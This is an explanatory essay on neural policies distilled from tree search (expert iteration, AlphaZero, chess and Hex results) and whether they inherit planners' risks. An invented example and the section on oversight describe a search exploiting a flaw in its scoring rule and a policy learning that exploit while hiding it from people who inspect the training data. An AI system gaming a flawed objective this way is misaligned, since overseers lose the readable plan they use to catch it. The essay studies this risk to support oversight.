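# Policies distilled from search, and whether they inherit the risks of the planners they imitate

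## What is a policy distilled from search, and why might it be risky?

A policy distilled from search is a neural network that has learned to copy the decisions of a planning program and then acts without that program. At each decision, the planner works out what different actions would lead to, while the network goes straight from the situation to an action. Researchers build such networks mostly because planning is slow. A chess engine may go through millions of positions before it moves, but a walking robot has only a fraction of a second to choose where to put its foot. The technique comes from work on game-playing programs and robotics. It interests people who work on AI safety because planners have some properties that cause concern and one that helps with oversight, and it is not obvious which of these the network inherits.

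### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the standard setup, in which an agent takes an action in some state and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. In chess, the state is the board position and the action is a move. The reward usually comes only at the end of the game, as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

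A policy, written π, is a rule that maps states to actions. More generally, π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a first. Reward and value can differ greatly. In chess, giving up a queen earns no reward, but the resulting position has a high value if it leads to checkmate.

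For example, a driver moves to a new town and wants to get to work as quickly as possible. From home she can take the high street, which reaches a bridge in 5 minutes, or the ring road, which reaches a roundabout in 8. Two roads lead from the bridge to work, taking 15 and 9 minutes, and two lead there from the roundabout, taking 4 and 11. On her first evening she adds up the four routes on a map (20, 14, 12 and 19 minutes) and chooses the ring road, although its first leg is slower.

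That evening she is a planner. Her map is a model of the environment, which means anything that predicts the state and reward that follow an action. The reward is minus the number of minutes spent, so the roundabout has a value of −4 if she takes the quick exit. Her list of routes is a very small search tree, with home as the root, each choice of road as a branch, and a score for each complete route.

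Three months later she no longer adds anything up. At the end of her street she turns towards the ring road, and at the roundabout she takes the quick exit. Only two rules remain, each linking a place to a turn. Together they are a policy. They get her to work in the same 12 minutes, but they don't include the minutes or the three routes she rejected.

Distillation is the machine version of this change, in which engineers train one system to reproduce the outputs of another. The comparison is imperfect because the driver can always get the map out again, whereas researchers need experiments to find out whether a distilled network retains anything like a map.

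A board game has too many possible continuations to list easily, so Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) uses a version for the board game Hex that runs 10,000 simulated games before each move. Each simulation descends the tree along moves that have scored well so far or that the search has hardly tried, then plays at random until someone wins. The program uses the result to update the statistics along that branch. After all the simulations, it plays the move it has explored most. Anthony and colleagues then trained a network on the search's choices and used the network to guide the next round of search, a loop they call expert iteration. They liken the search to slow, deliberate reasoning and the network to intuition.

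What the network does is also called amortized planning, after the accounting term for spreading a cost over a long period of use. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong search-based engine, score every legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds a move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the scores. During a game, the network scores each legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score, without searching through sequences of moves. Stockfish did all the searching beforehand, when it scored the moves used for training.

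Those networks learned the planner's scores rather than its moves, but the result is still a policy, because "play the move with the highest predicted score" is a rule that turns a position into an action. The idea also applies outside board games. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) worked with a simulated four-legged "ant" and a simulated humanoid robot with 20 degrees of freedom. Their planner used a learned model of the body's movements to look a short way ahead, carried out the first action of the best plan, and planned again at the next step. They trained a policy on the planner's behaviour, and that policy could control the body without planning.

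### Neither model-based nor model-free

Reinforcement learning agents can be model-based or model-free. A model-based agent chooses actions using an explicit model of its environment. This model can be the rules of a game, as Plaat notes, or the agent can learn it from experience. A model-free agent acts on a learned policy or value function, without a separate model.

In another of Plaat's stories, a newcomer to a neighbourhood finds a route to the supermarket by trial and error, memorises it and from then on always takes it. Plaat uses the story to explain why learners should sometimes try something new, but here I use it to compare the shopper with the driver who had the map. After a few months both drive by habit, and a passenger could not tell from the driving which of them had ever planned. The shopper's habit came from roads he had tried, while the driver's came from comparing four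 routes, three of which she may never have driven.

A distilled policy resembles the driver's habit. It looks model-free when it runs, because it takes in a position and outputs a move. But its training examples are the results of model-based calculation, which included lines of play that no game ever reached. Neither "model-free" nor "model-based" alone describes both how the policy runs and where its training examples came from.

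Byravan and colleagues avoid the choice by describing a spectrum. Policies from model-free learning are at one end. They need little computation to run but often generalise poorly beyond the situations they trained on. Planning with a model is at the other end. It may generalise to more situations if the model is accurate there, but it needs far more computation per action. Their own agent lies in between. It uses a planner to improve its behaviour during training, and its policy learns from the result.

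The line between planning and model-free policies is blurred even in chess. One design that Ruoss and colleagues tested applies the rules to each legal move, scores the resulting positions with a network, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Few people would call this serious planning, but it isn't strictly model-free either, because it uses a model to look one move ahead. For safety, it is more informative to ask what computation runs when the system acts and what computation produced its training data.

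### The network alone and the network with search

The usual example on this subject is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The name covers two systems that are easily confused.

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes a network that learned by playing millions of games against itself. In matches, the network guided a Monte Carlo tree search through about 60,000 chess positions a second. Stockfish, its main chess opponent, searched roughly 60 million a second, but AlphaZero's search was still large over a game with three hours on the clock. The AlphaZero that won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six was therefore a network combined with a planner.

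The network can still play without search, since it produces a probability for every move by itself, but it is then a different player. Ruoss and colleagues list the two separately in their comparison, with one entry for AlphaZero using 400 simulations per move and another for AlphaZero's policy network with no search. They include the same pair for Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's design. Only the entries without search are distilled policies in the sense used here.

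A network can absorb the results of a good deal of search and still be used to assist further search instead of replacing it. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) notes that MCTS methods can need hundreds or thousands of model evaluations per action during training, and sometimes more than a million simulations per step afterwards. It proposes storing the value estimates from past searches in a network and starting later searches from them, so that a small amount of search is more effective.

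AlphaZero's match results, and the stories about its style, describe the network and search combined, so a claim about distilled policies needs a test with the search switched off. Even then, a finding that the network alone is harmless would not automatically apply to what other people might build from it, because anyone who has the network and the rules of the game can add a search back.

### What planners bring with them

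Three properties of planners matter for the comparison. They choose actions for their expected outcomes, they find strategies that nobody foresaw, and they leave a plan that people can read.

A system acts for outcomes when it chooses an action because of what its model predicts will follow and how its objective scores the result. The driver took the slower first leg because the total was lower. Silver and colleagues report the same pattern in AlphaZero, which gives up pieces early in a game for advantages that appear only much later. No programmer wrote a rule for when to make such a sacrifice. A related term, consequentialist behaviour, refers to behaviour that reliably brings about certain outcomes across varied situations, whatever computation produces it. The definition is this broad because a network might behave this way without running a search.

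The strategies are unforeseen because the designers specify so little. AlphaZero began with random play and the rules of each game. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the strongest shogi players in history, remarked that it would move its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory and apparently into danger, and remain in control. The best-known case is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move went against centuries of accepted thinking about the game. Silver and colleagues present these surprises as creativity and draw no conclusion about safety. There is little reason to draw one from a board game, where winning is the only goal.

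Problems arise when the score omits something people care about. A route planner that considers only travel time may send the driver through a hospital's ambulance entrance. This is an unintended strategy, one that does well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. Habu's remark and move 37 don't show where such ideas come from, because in both programs a trained network and a search produced the moves together.

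Search helps overseers by producing a plan they can read before the program acts, which leaves time to intervene. For every position in the tree, the MCTS used by Anthony and colleagues stores how many times the search has visited it, and for every move, how many times the search tried it and the total reward from those simulations. A person with access to the tree can start at the current position and follow the most-visited branch to see the continuation that the program's choice is based on. They can also see the neglected branches and their scores. The tree records that a line scored well over some hundreds of simulations, but it doesn't explain why, as a person might, so the reader has to work that out.

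The network is trained on very little of this record. Anthony and colleagues mention that a vector of well under one kilobyte can summarise each plan, which makes it easier to spread the work over many computers. In their preferred method, the network learns from the share of simulations that went to each available move, but not from the lines of play in the search tree that made one move look better than another.

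A distilled policy may still pursue outcomes through strategies nobody foresaw, but without the plan that people could read. Overseers would then face much the same behaviour with less warning.

The opposing view is that a policy does not learn to plan by copying a planner's choices, so it may not inherit the planner's pursuit of outcomes or its inventiveness. It would instead learn a large set of habits that are reliable in situations where the planner's examples were plentiful and aimless elsewhere.

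## How does training turn a search into a policy?

A network trained to imitate a planner may learn to pursue outcomes as the planner does, or it may learn only a set of habits, depending partly on what training gives it to copy. In expert iteration, each training example pairs a situation with a short summary of which actions a search favored there.

### One round of expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues started from imitation learning, an older method in which a learner (they call it the apprentice) trains on the decisions of an expert. This normally requires an expert that is already good, and for many problems nobody has one. They built the expert from the apprentice, using the apprentice's network to guide a tree search. The search usually plays better than the network does alone, so the network can improve by learning to imitate it.

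One round has four steps:

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. The program runs a tree search from each position and stores what the search preferred.
3. A new apprentice trains on these pairs of positions and preferences.
4. The program rebuilds the search around the new apprentice, and the next round begins.

The training positions come from the apprentice's own games, even though it is the weaker player, because these are closer to the positions it will meet when it plays alone. A network that has studied only expert games plays badly after its first mistake, because the mistake leads to a position that no expert game contained. Positions from the apprentice's games also take less time to generate. The program keeps only one position per game, since positions from the same game are too similar to add much.

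In this loop, the search works out strong moves for one position at a time, and its results don't carry over to other positions. The network generalises from those results, so training on one position affects its moves in thousands of similar ones. A round of training can improve play more when the search is much stronger than the current apprentice, but the actual gain also depends on how closely the new apprentice matches the search.

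In the basic version, every round discards the old examples and trains on new ones. Anthony and colleagues also tried an "online" version that adds each round's examples to the earlier ones. It learned considerably faster, but its later apprentices still train partly on the choices of early, weaker searches.

### How the search decides where to look

At every position s that is already in the tree, a simulation takes the move a with the highest value of this formula, known as UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees):

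UCT(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √( log n(s) / n(s, a) )

Here n(s) is the number of visits to the position, n(s, a) is the number of times the search tried move a there, and r(s, a) is the total reward from those tries. The first term is the move's average reward so far. The second is a bonus that favors rarely tried moves. It shrinks when the search tries the move and slowly grows while the search tries others. The constant c sets the size of this bonus.

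Expert iteration adds another bonus for moves that the network favours:

w π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Anthony and colleagues set w to 100. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 25 after one visit, far more than any average result in a game where a win counts as 1. After 99 visits, the bonus has fallen to 0.5. The network therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and the simulation results gradually become the main influence.

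### What the network copies

At the end of a search, every move at the root, the current position, has a visit count. The program can turn these counts into a training target in two ways. One is to keep only the move with the most visits, a*, and penalise the network for giving it a low probability:

L = −log π(a*|s)

The other is to keep each move's share of the visits and train the network to match all of them:

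L = −Σₐ [n(s, a) / n(s)] log π(a|s)

This second loss is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

Suppose the search gives one move 5,100 of its 10,000 visits and another move 4,900. Training on the chosen move alone treats the second move as wrong, while training on visit shares treats the two as nearly equal. With visit shares, the penalty for confusing moves of similar strength is small, so training can focus on positions where the search had a clear preference. In Hex, networks trained in these two ways predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the other. Visit shares also suit the next round of training, because the new search will use the network's probability for every move, including those the last search rejected.

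Both targets discard everything below the root. However large the tree, the training example has at most one number for each legal move.

### The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero version

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, whose network has two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives a single number, v, that estimates who will win. The search picks the move with the highest total of

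Q(s, a) + c π(a|s) √n(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions that simulations have reached through move a. The rest is again a bonus that favours moves the network likes and the search has rarely tried.

The evaluations come from the value head. The basic Hex search played random moves to the end of the game, but AlphaGo Zero stops each simulation at the first position that is new to the tree. The value head scores that position, and the program uses the score to update the averages along the branch. The search therefore doesn't have to look as far ahead, and the policy head reduces the number of moves it has to consider.

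In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it chose at random in proportion to the visit counts, so that the games would differ. After that, it always played the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise, with a quarter of the weight, into the network's probabilities at the root, so that every move had some chance of being tried. Without the noise, the search might never visit a move enough to reveal that the network had underrated it.

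For each turn the program stored the position, the search's move probabilities t(a), and the eventual result z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The network then trained on the loss

ℓ = (z − v)² − Σₐ t(a) log π(a|s) + 0.0001 ‖θ‖²

The first term corrects the value head's prediction of the result, and the middle term is the same cross-entropy as before. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small so that the network doesn't merely memorise its examples.

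The result z comes from games in which the search chose every move. The value head therefore learns to predict how a position turns out when the network plays with search, and it may be too optimistic about positions that the network has to play alone. Anthony and colleagues trained their value network on games that the apprentice played without search, because they didn't have enough computation to generate enough games with search. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did.

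*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which kept this loss but changed some details. AlphaZero counts a draw as 0, so v estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network had to win more than 55% of a 400-game match to replace it. AlphaZero dropped the match and used the latest network. Most of its chips were used for search, with 5,000 of Google's TPUs generating the games and 64 of a newer generation training the network on them.

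### An invented example

Suppose a program plays a game for points and has three legal moves, A, B and C. Because of a flaw in the scoring rule, C leads three steps later to points the designers never meant to award. The network strongly favours A. The search tries A first, but it also tries the other moves, finds the extra points that C leads to, and spends most of its 100 simulations on C.

| Move | Network's probability | Search visits | Training target | Target minus probability |
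|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.08 | 10 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.68 |

Before training, the cross-entropy between the target and the network's probabilities is

−(0.20 log 0.90 + 0.10 log 0.08 + 0.70 log 0.02) ≈ 3.01 nats

The loss is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Most of the starting loss, about 2.74, comes from C, to which the network gave a very low probability. Training can lower the total to about 0.80 but no further, because the target divides its probability among three moves. The last column of the table shows how strongly this example pushes each move up or down in the layer that produces the network's probabilities. If the program used the chosen-move target instead, the loss would start at 3.91 and training would push the probability of C towards 1.

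The target (0.20, 0.10, 0.70) does not show the flaw, because the search could have produced the same three numbers if C had led to an equally large but legitimate gain. A person checking the training data would see that the search came to prefer C, but would have to run their own search to find out why.

Even the size of C's advantage is hard to infer from the target. AlphaGo Zero's search always takes the move with the highest total, so the moves' totals tend to become equal as the search goes on. With c = 1, the bonuses after 100 visits are about 0.43 for A, 0.07 for B and almost zero for C. If the totals are equal, C's average score must be about 0.43 higher than A's but only about 0.07 higher than B's, even though C has seven times as many visits as B.

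The value head's target has the same limitation, because it is a single number that records only that the game went well. The network can still learn the whole route to the extra points. After playing C, the program searches again at each position it reaches and stores another example. The network can learn each move from a separate example, even though none of the examples connects C with the points. The next round's search then starts from a network that already favours C.

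### Why the search's choices are an improvement

Policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning procedure, alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. Silver and colleagues present AlphaGo Zero as an approximate form of this procedure. The search turns the network's policy into a stronger one, and training then "projects" the stronger policy back into the network, which means finding the closest match the network can represent.

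The simplest improvement step looks one move ahead and picks the best option. A tree search looks many moves ahead, so one round can improve the policy by more. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) ran expert iteration in Hex with three search methods of different strength. Stronger searches trained better networks, and the differences grew over training because each round built on the one before.

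This doesn't yet explain why visit counts should make a good target, given that they are a by-product of a formula that researchers designed by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a mathematical reason. They proved that the visit shares in AlphaZero's search track the solution of an optimisation problem:

find the probabilities y that maximise Σₐ q(a) y(a) − λ KL(π, y)

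In the first part, q(a) is the search's average score for move a, so the sum is larger when y puts more probability on high-scoring moves. KL(π, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the network's current policy π. It is zero when the two are equal and infinite if y gives no probability to a move that has some under π. This is why a poor move like A keeps some probability in the target.

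The weight λ sets how strongly the network's existing policy holds the result back. After N simulations with |A| legal moves, it is

λ = c √N / (|A| + N)

With three moves, λ is about 0.1c after 100 simulations and 0.01c after 10,000. A longer search therefore depends more on its own scores and less on the network's earlier preferences.

The proof depends on where each new simulation goes. At the root, AlphaZero's formula always selects the move for which one more visit would increase the objective fastest. Grill and colleagues also show that the selected move's share of visits is never above its share in the exact solution. If the solution stayed fixed, no move's final share would differ from its share in the solution by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is about 0.02 for three moves and 100 simulations. In a real search the scores keep changing, so this is an idealised figure.

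In this result, "improvement" means doing better on an objective that contains only the search's scores and the network's earlier policy. The result therefore holds whether or not the scores reflect what the designers wanted. In the invented example, moving probability from A to C counts as an improvement because q(C) includes the unintended points.

Grill and colleagues point out that visit shares have weaknesses as a target when the search is short. With only a few simulations, the shares are coarse fractions, and a move the search never tries gets a share of zero. If the search finds a strong line late, too few simulations may remain for the visit counts to reflect it. If the program in the example had found the extra points on its 95th simulation, C's share could have been no more than about 0.06.

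As a remedy, Grill and colleagues tested computing the exact solution from the scores and training on that. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, this change to the target accounted for most of the gain from their improved algorithm with five simulations per move, but made no noticeable difference with 50. The exact solution also changes as soon as a score does, so the target would immediately reflect a discovery late in the search, whether it was a brilliant move or a flaw in the scoring.

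### Learning without a search

Policy-gradient methods train a network on its own games with no search to copy. In the best-known version, REINFORCE, the program plays a game and then updates the network's weights by

θ ← θ + α R Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where R is the result of the game, α is the size of the step, and the sum runs over the moves the network made. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, every move in a won game becomes more likely and every move in a lost game less likely, whether or not it affected the result.

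The network then has to discover strategies as well as generalise them. In the example, it would play C only once in 50 attempts. If the route to the extra points also required two later moves, each with a probability of 0.02, the network would play all three about once in 125,000 attempts and would have nothing to learn from until then. A search may find the route within a single turn and provide the route's first move as a training example.

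In 2017, Anthony and colleagues compared the two approaches on Hex, using the same network design and starting network for both. For a given number of network evaluations, expert iteration learned stronger policies and improved steadily from round to round. They suggest that the search kept plans from depending too much on one opponent, because it considers several replies to each move.

This matters for safety because a network trained on a search can acquire strategies it would have been very unlikely to find by itself. The difference from policy-gradient training is only one of degree, since policy-gradient training may find rare strategies by luck over millions of games, and a search guided by the network can miss strategies that the network rates very low.

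Grill and colleagues also point out that many policy-gradient methods can be written as small steps on the same kind of objective as AlphaZero's, a sum of scores minus a penalty for changing the policy. The difference is in the source of the scores, which a model-free method estimates from games it has played and AlphaZero estimates from a tree of simulated games.

*Policy Gradient Search* combines the two. Its planner copies the network and trains the copy by policy gradient on simulated continuations of the current game. It then stores each move's share of the visits at the root as the target. The planner builds no search tree below the root, so a record saved for later inspection would contain a slightly altered network and some visit counts.

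### A target from the whole tree

Root visit shares are the usual training target, but designers can choose others. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm for jobs such as packing objects onto a shelf, where an early placement can block a later one. An action consists of a grasp and a placement, and there are infinitely many of each, so the policy proposes a batch of candidates and a physics simulator discards those the arm can't carry out. The rest become the branches, or edges, of the search tree.

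Training uses edges from throughout the search tree, so the policy learns to propose any feasible action that the search tried, whether or not it led to completing the task. A separate value function learns to predict the fraction of explored endings following each action in which the robot completed the task. When the robot works without search, the policy proposes candidate actions and the value function picks one.

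Saha and colleagues also tried training the policy only on edges from successful plans. In the next round of search, the policy trained on all feasible edges reached a success rate of 52.8%, against 32.3% for the one trained only on successes. They attribute this to the narrower training set, which leaves out partial plans that made good progress but didn't finish. The result is suggestive at most, because the reported margins are very wide (±38.9 and ±24.9 points). The larger training set also had 8,655 examples against 1,868, so the advantage could come from the number of examples as much as from their kind.

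The design also affects which parts of the system an overseer would have to examine. A network trained on visit shares encodes the search's preferences in its move probabilities. In the robot system, the policy mostly encodes what the arm can do, and the value function encodes most of the preference for one outcome over another. An overseer who examined only the robot's policy would learn little about what the whole system tends to bring about.

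The robot's search follows a progress score, such as the fraction of the objects' total volume that is already on the shelf. The value function's target counts only completed tasks, so a flaw in the progress score would not enter the target directly, unlike the flaw in the A, B and C example. But Saha and colleagues warn that a misaligned progress score can bias the search, and the search determines which actions the training data contain.

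## How much of the planner's strength does the policy keep?

Games make it possible to measure what a policy loses in distillation, because the policy and the planner can play each other or the same opponents. Researchers usually report the result in Elo points, a rating scale from chess. If a player's rating is D points below its opponent's, its expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

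where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player 200 points behind should score about 0.24, and one 400 points behind about 0.09. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating means little apart from the group of opponents it came from.

### Hex: a policy that caught up

The clearest case of a policy matching its planner comes from Hex. Before running the full expert iteration loop, Anthony and colleagues tested the imitation step alone. They trained a network to imitate a plain Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move with no network to guide it. After training on 100,000 of the search's decisions, the network still chose a different move from the search in about 47% of positions. Training on three more batches of 100,000 decisions, on positions from the network's own games, made it 120 Elo points stronger. The final network won 87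 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate.

The two figures describe different networks, which partly explains how a policy could disagree with the search so often and still play as well. The 47% belongs to the first network, and the 87 wins belong to one trained on four times as much data. But the first network can't have been very weak either. Subtracting the 120 points suggests that it would have won about 37% of its games against the search, while disagreeing with it on nearly half the moves.

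Most of the puzzle comes from how errors are counted. The 47% includes every disagreement with the search, whether the network's move turns a win into a loss or is just as good as the search's. Hex has many harmless disagreements. A player wins by connecting two opposite edges of the board, and the order of the moves doesn't matter, so if a connection needs two particular cells, either may be a good place to start. The search isn't perfectly consistent either, because its random games can easily reverse the ranking of two nearly equal moves from one run to the next. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Chessformer* about chess networks, which cannot predict a search with 100% accuracy because the search's games involve chance and many positions have several good moves.

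Training on visit shares also helps, because it puts more weight on the more serious errors. The network may even play better than the search in some positions, because each search makes random mistakes and a network trained on 400,000 searches can average some of them out.

A score of 54% over only 162 games is compatible with a network anywhere from about 30 Elo points weaker than the search to about 80 points stronger. Imitation also doesn't always work this well. Anthony and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari video games in which a network trained on 800,000 decisions of a tree search still played much worse than the search.

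The Hex planner was also weak. The strongest of these networks had caught up with it, and when Anthony and colleagues used that network to guide the search, the new search won 97% of its games against the old one, a difference of about 600 Elo points.

### Go: a policy far behind

When the planner is strong, a policy trained to imitate it can be much weaker, as AlphaGo Zero shows. Silver and colleagues entered the finished program in a tournament both with its search and as a "raw" network, which played its highest-probability move. The program reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

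The gap is 2,130 points, and the formula gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^5.325) ≈ 1 / 211,000

Every game in this setting ends in a win or a loss, so the network should win about one game in 211,000 against the same network with search.

Nobody has played enough games to check this. The ratings connect the raw network to AlphaGo Zero partly through programs of intermediate strength. The raw network is 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan is 595 points below AlphaGo Lee, which is 1,119 below AlphaGo Master, which is 327 below AlphaGo Zero. The calculation assumes that these gaps can be added, which treats skill at Go as a single quantity.

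The assumption works well enough for small rating gaps. A gap of 327 points predicts that AlphaGo Zero would score 87% against AlphaGo Master, and in a separate match with longer thinking times it won 89 games out of 100. For large gaps, match results provide very little information. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, which is the expected score whether its chance of losing a game was one in a thousand or one in a million. An error of 100 points in the total gap would also change the odds by a factor of 1.8. We can safely conclude that the raw network would lose almost every game, but the exact figure is unreliable.

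The planner in this comparison also had more time than the planner that produced the training data. In AlphaGo Zero's first training run, which used a smaller network, each self-play search took about 0.4 seconds, while the tournament allowed 5 seconds per move. Some of the 2,130-point gap presumably comes from the extra search, so the gap between the network and the planner it learned to imitate was probably smaller.

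### Why chess ratings disagree

The results for chess are harder to interpret because the ratings come from different groups of opponents. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations has a rating of 2895 from blitz games against humans on Lichess, a chess website, and 2299 from a tournament against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use these two ratings as a warning in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. If both were on the same scale, the formula would give the network an expected score of 97% against itself.

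Published Lichess ratings for Leela Chess Zero's policy network differ. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) state that the network they studied reaches over 2600 without search. That rating belongs to a public bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network, and they expected their own to be somewhat stronger. For *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) put the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied on Lichess as its own bot, where it was rated 2306 in bullet (the fastest of the three formats), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid.

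So the network that should have been stronger was rated at least 300 points lower. One likely reason is that Sandmann and colleagues had their bot choose its first five moves at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities, to vary its openings. This can put the bot in a bad position before it starts playing its best moves. The two bots also played different opponents, and a Lichess rating depends on the opponents a bot faces. Even the gap between bullet and blitz ratings is probably due more to the opponents than to the network, which does the same computation for each move however much time is on the clock.

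These ratings don't settle how the networks compare with human masters. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster", which other papers have used for such networks, because almost all the evidence from games against humans comes from online blitz. Blitz leaves a person little time to calculate, but the short time limit doesn't weaken a network that doesn't search. No one had tested these networks in the slow games that decide human titles.

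### Stronger players without search

Monroe and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by entering several networks in one tournament. They fixed the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues at its published rating of 2299 and rated the others relative to it. Their own network, a transformer with 191 million parameters, learned from games in which Leela's search examined 600 positions per move.

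Some of the players in the tournament make the move with the highest probability. The others evaluate each legal move, using either the network's value estimate for the resulting position or its predicted score for the move, and choose the best one. Computation is measured in billions of arithmetic operations per move.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Leela network, by probability | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
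| Older Leela network, by value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | 2044 ± 42 | 86.2% | 14.2 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million parameters | 2257 ± 36 | 92.7% | 215 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Monroe and colleagues, by probability | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Monroe and colleagues, by value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |

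The strongest player that doesn't use the rules to look even one move ahead is rated 2374. At that rating, it should score about 61% against the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues while using less than a fiftieth of the computation.

The older Leela network is almost the same size as the new one, yet it is 278 points weaker when both play by probability. The strength kept after distillation therefore depends on the student network as well as the teacher. The two networks may also differ in their training, but Monroe and colleagues isolated the effect of design by training small networks on the same data and changing only how they represent the relation between squares. The best version was 83 points stronger than the simplest. In their early experiments, changing the network that guided the search behind the training games made almost no difference, and they suggest that the strength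 of the teacher's play matters far more than the design of the network it uses.

Improving the policy also improves the planner that uses it. The new network raised the full Leela engine's rating by more than 100 Elo points over the older network, and engines that used it beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. A policy can therefore improve without getting closer in strength to the planner built around it.

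### What imitation misses

The remaining weakness may come from the training method, and a network might do better if it learned to play without search. Miłosz and colleagues give two arguments for this view. First, the search's visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who will not search. A search can choose a sacrifice that works only if four exact moves follow, because it will search again before each one, but a network without search may get the second move wrong. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, not from the network's own games.

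They trained Monroe and colleagues' network further through self-play without search, so that it was rewarded for winning with its own abilities. They compared several ways of keeping its play varied. The largest gain on their rating list was 16.6 points (±8.3). In 1,000 games against the original network, that version won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Since it was the best of many configurations, some of the gain is probably luck. This quick correction for the two problems changed little, though the training lasted only about 2,000 steps and a longer run might produce larger gains.

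A network trained only on chess puzzles solved 96.8% of a set of 100,000 puzzles, compared with 93.9% for the original, yet it was 258 Elo points weaker in games. Solving puzzles is a narrower skill than playing chess, where most positions have no hidden winning move. In Hex, a network with a high error rate still played well, so neither kind of accuracy can replace a measurement of playing strength.

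Puzzles are still useful for finding out where a network's strength runs out. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original network on positions with a forced checkmate, counting a position as solved only if every move on the way was correct:

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Some of this decline occurs because the chances of finding each move multiply. A player who finds each move 90% of the time will find five in a row only 59% of the time. The decline still matters in practice, because one wrong move in a long forced sequence can waste all the right ones before it. The further training raised the figure for mates in four to about 81%.

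Search can repair many such failures without changing the network. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which Leela's policy chooses the wrong first move, although an earlier stage of its computation favoured the right one. They then ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training games, guided by the same network, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The figure would probably be lower for the network's mistakes in general, because they selected puzzles whose later moves the network gets right. Even so, there is a group of positions in which the policy fails and the planner almost never does, which is not apparent from the network's average rating.

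### Paying for strength in advance

The Hex network's training data took 400,000 searches to generate, about as much searching as the planner would do to make 400,000 moves. If we ignore the computation used to train the network, distillation saves computation once the policy has made more than about 400,000 moves.

More computation during play also makes a player stronger, but the gain can be small. In Hex, when the plain search was given twice as many simulations, it won only 56% of games against the original version, a gain of about 42 points. If every doubling brought the same gain, matching the 600 points gained by adding the trained network would take about 14 doublings, or more than 10,000 times as many simulations. The gain per doubling is unlikely to stay constant, but the comparison indicates how much search a good network can replace. The network also halved the speed of the search,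 which is equivalent to losing one doubling.

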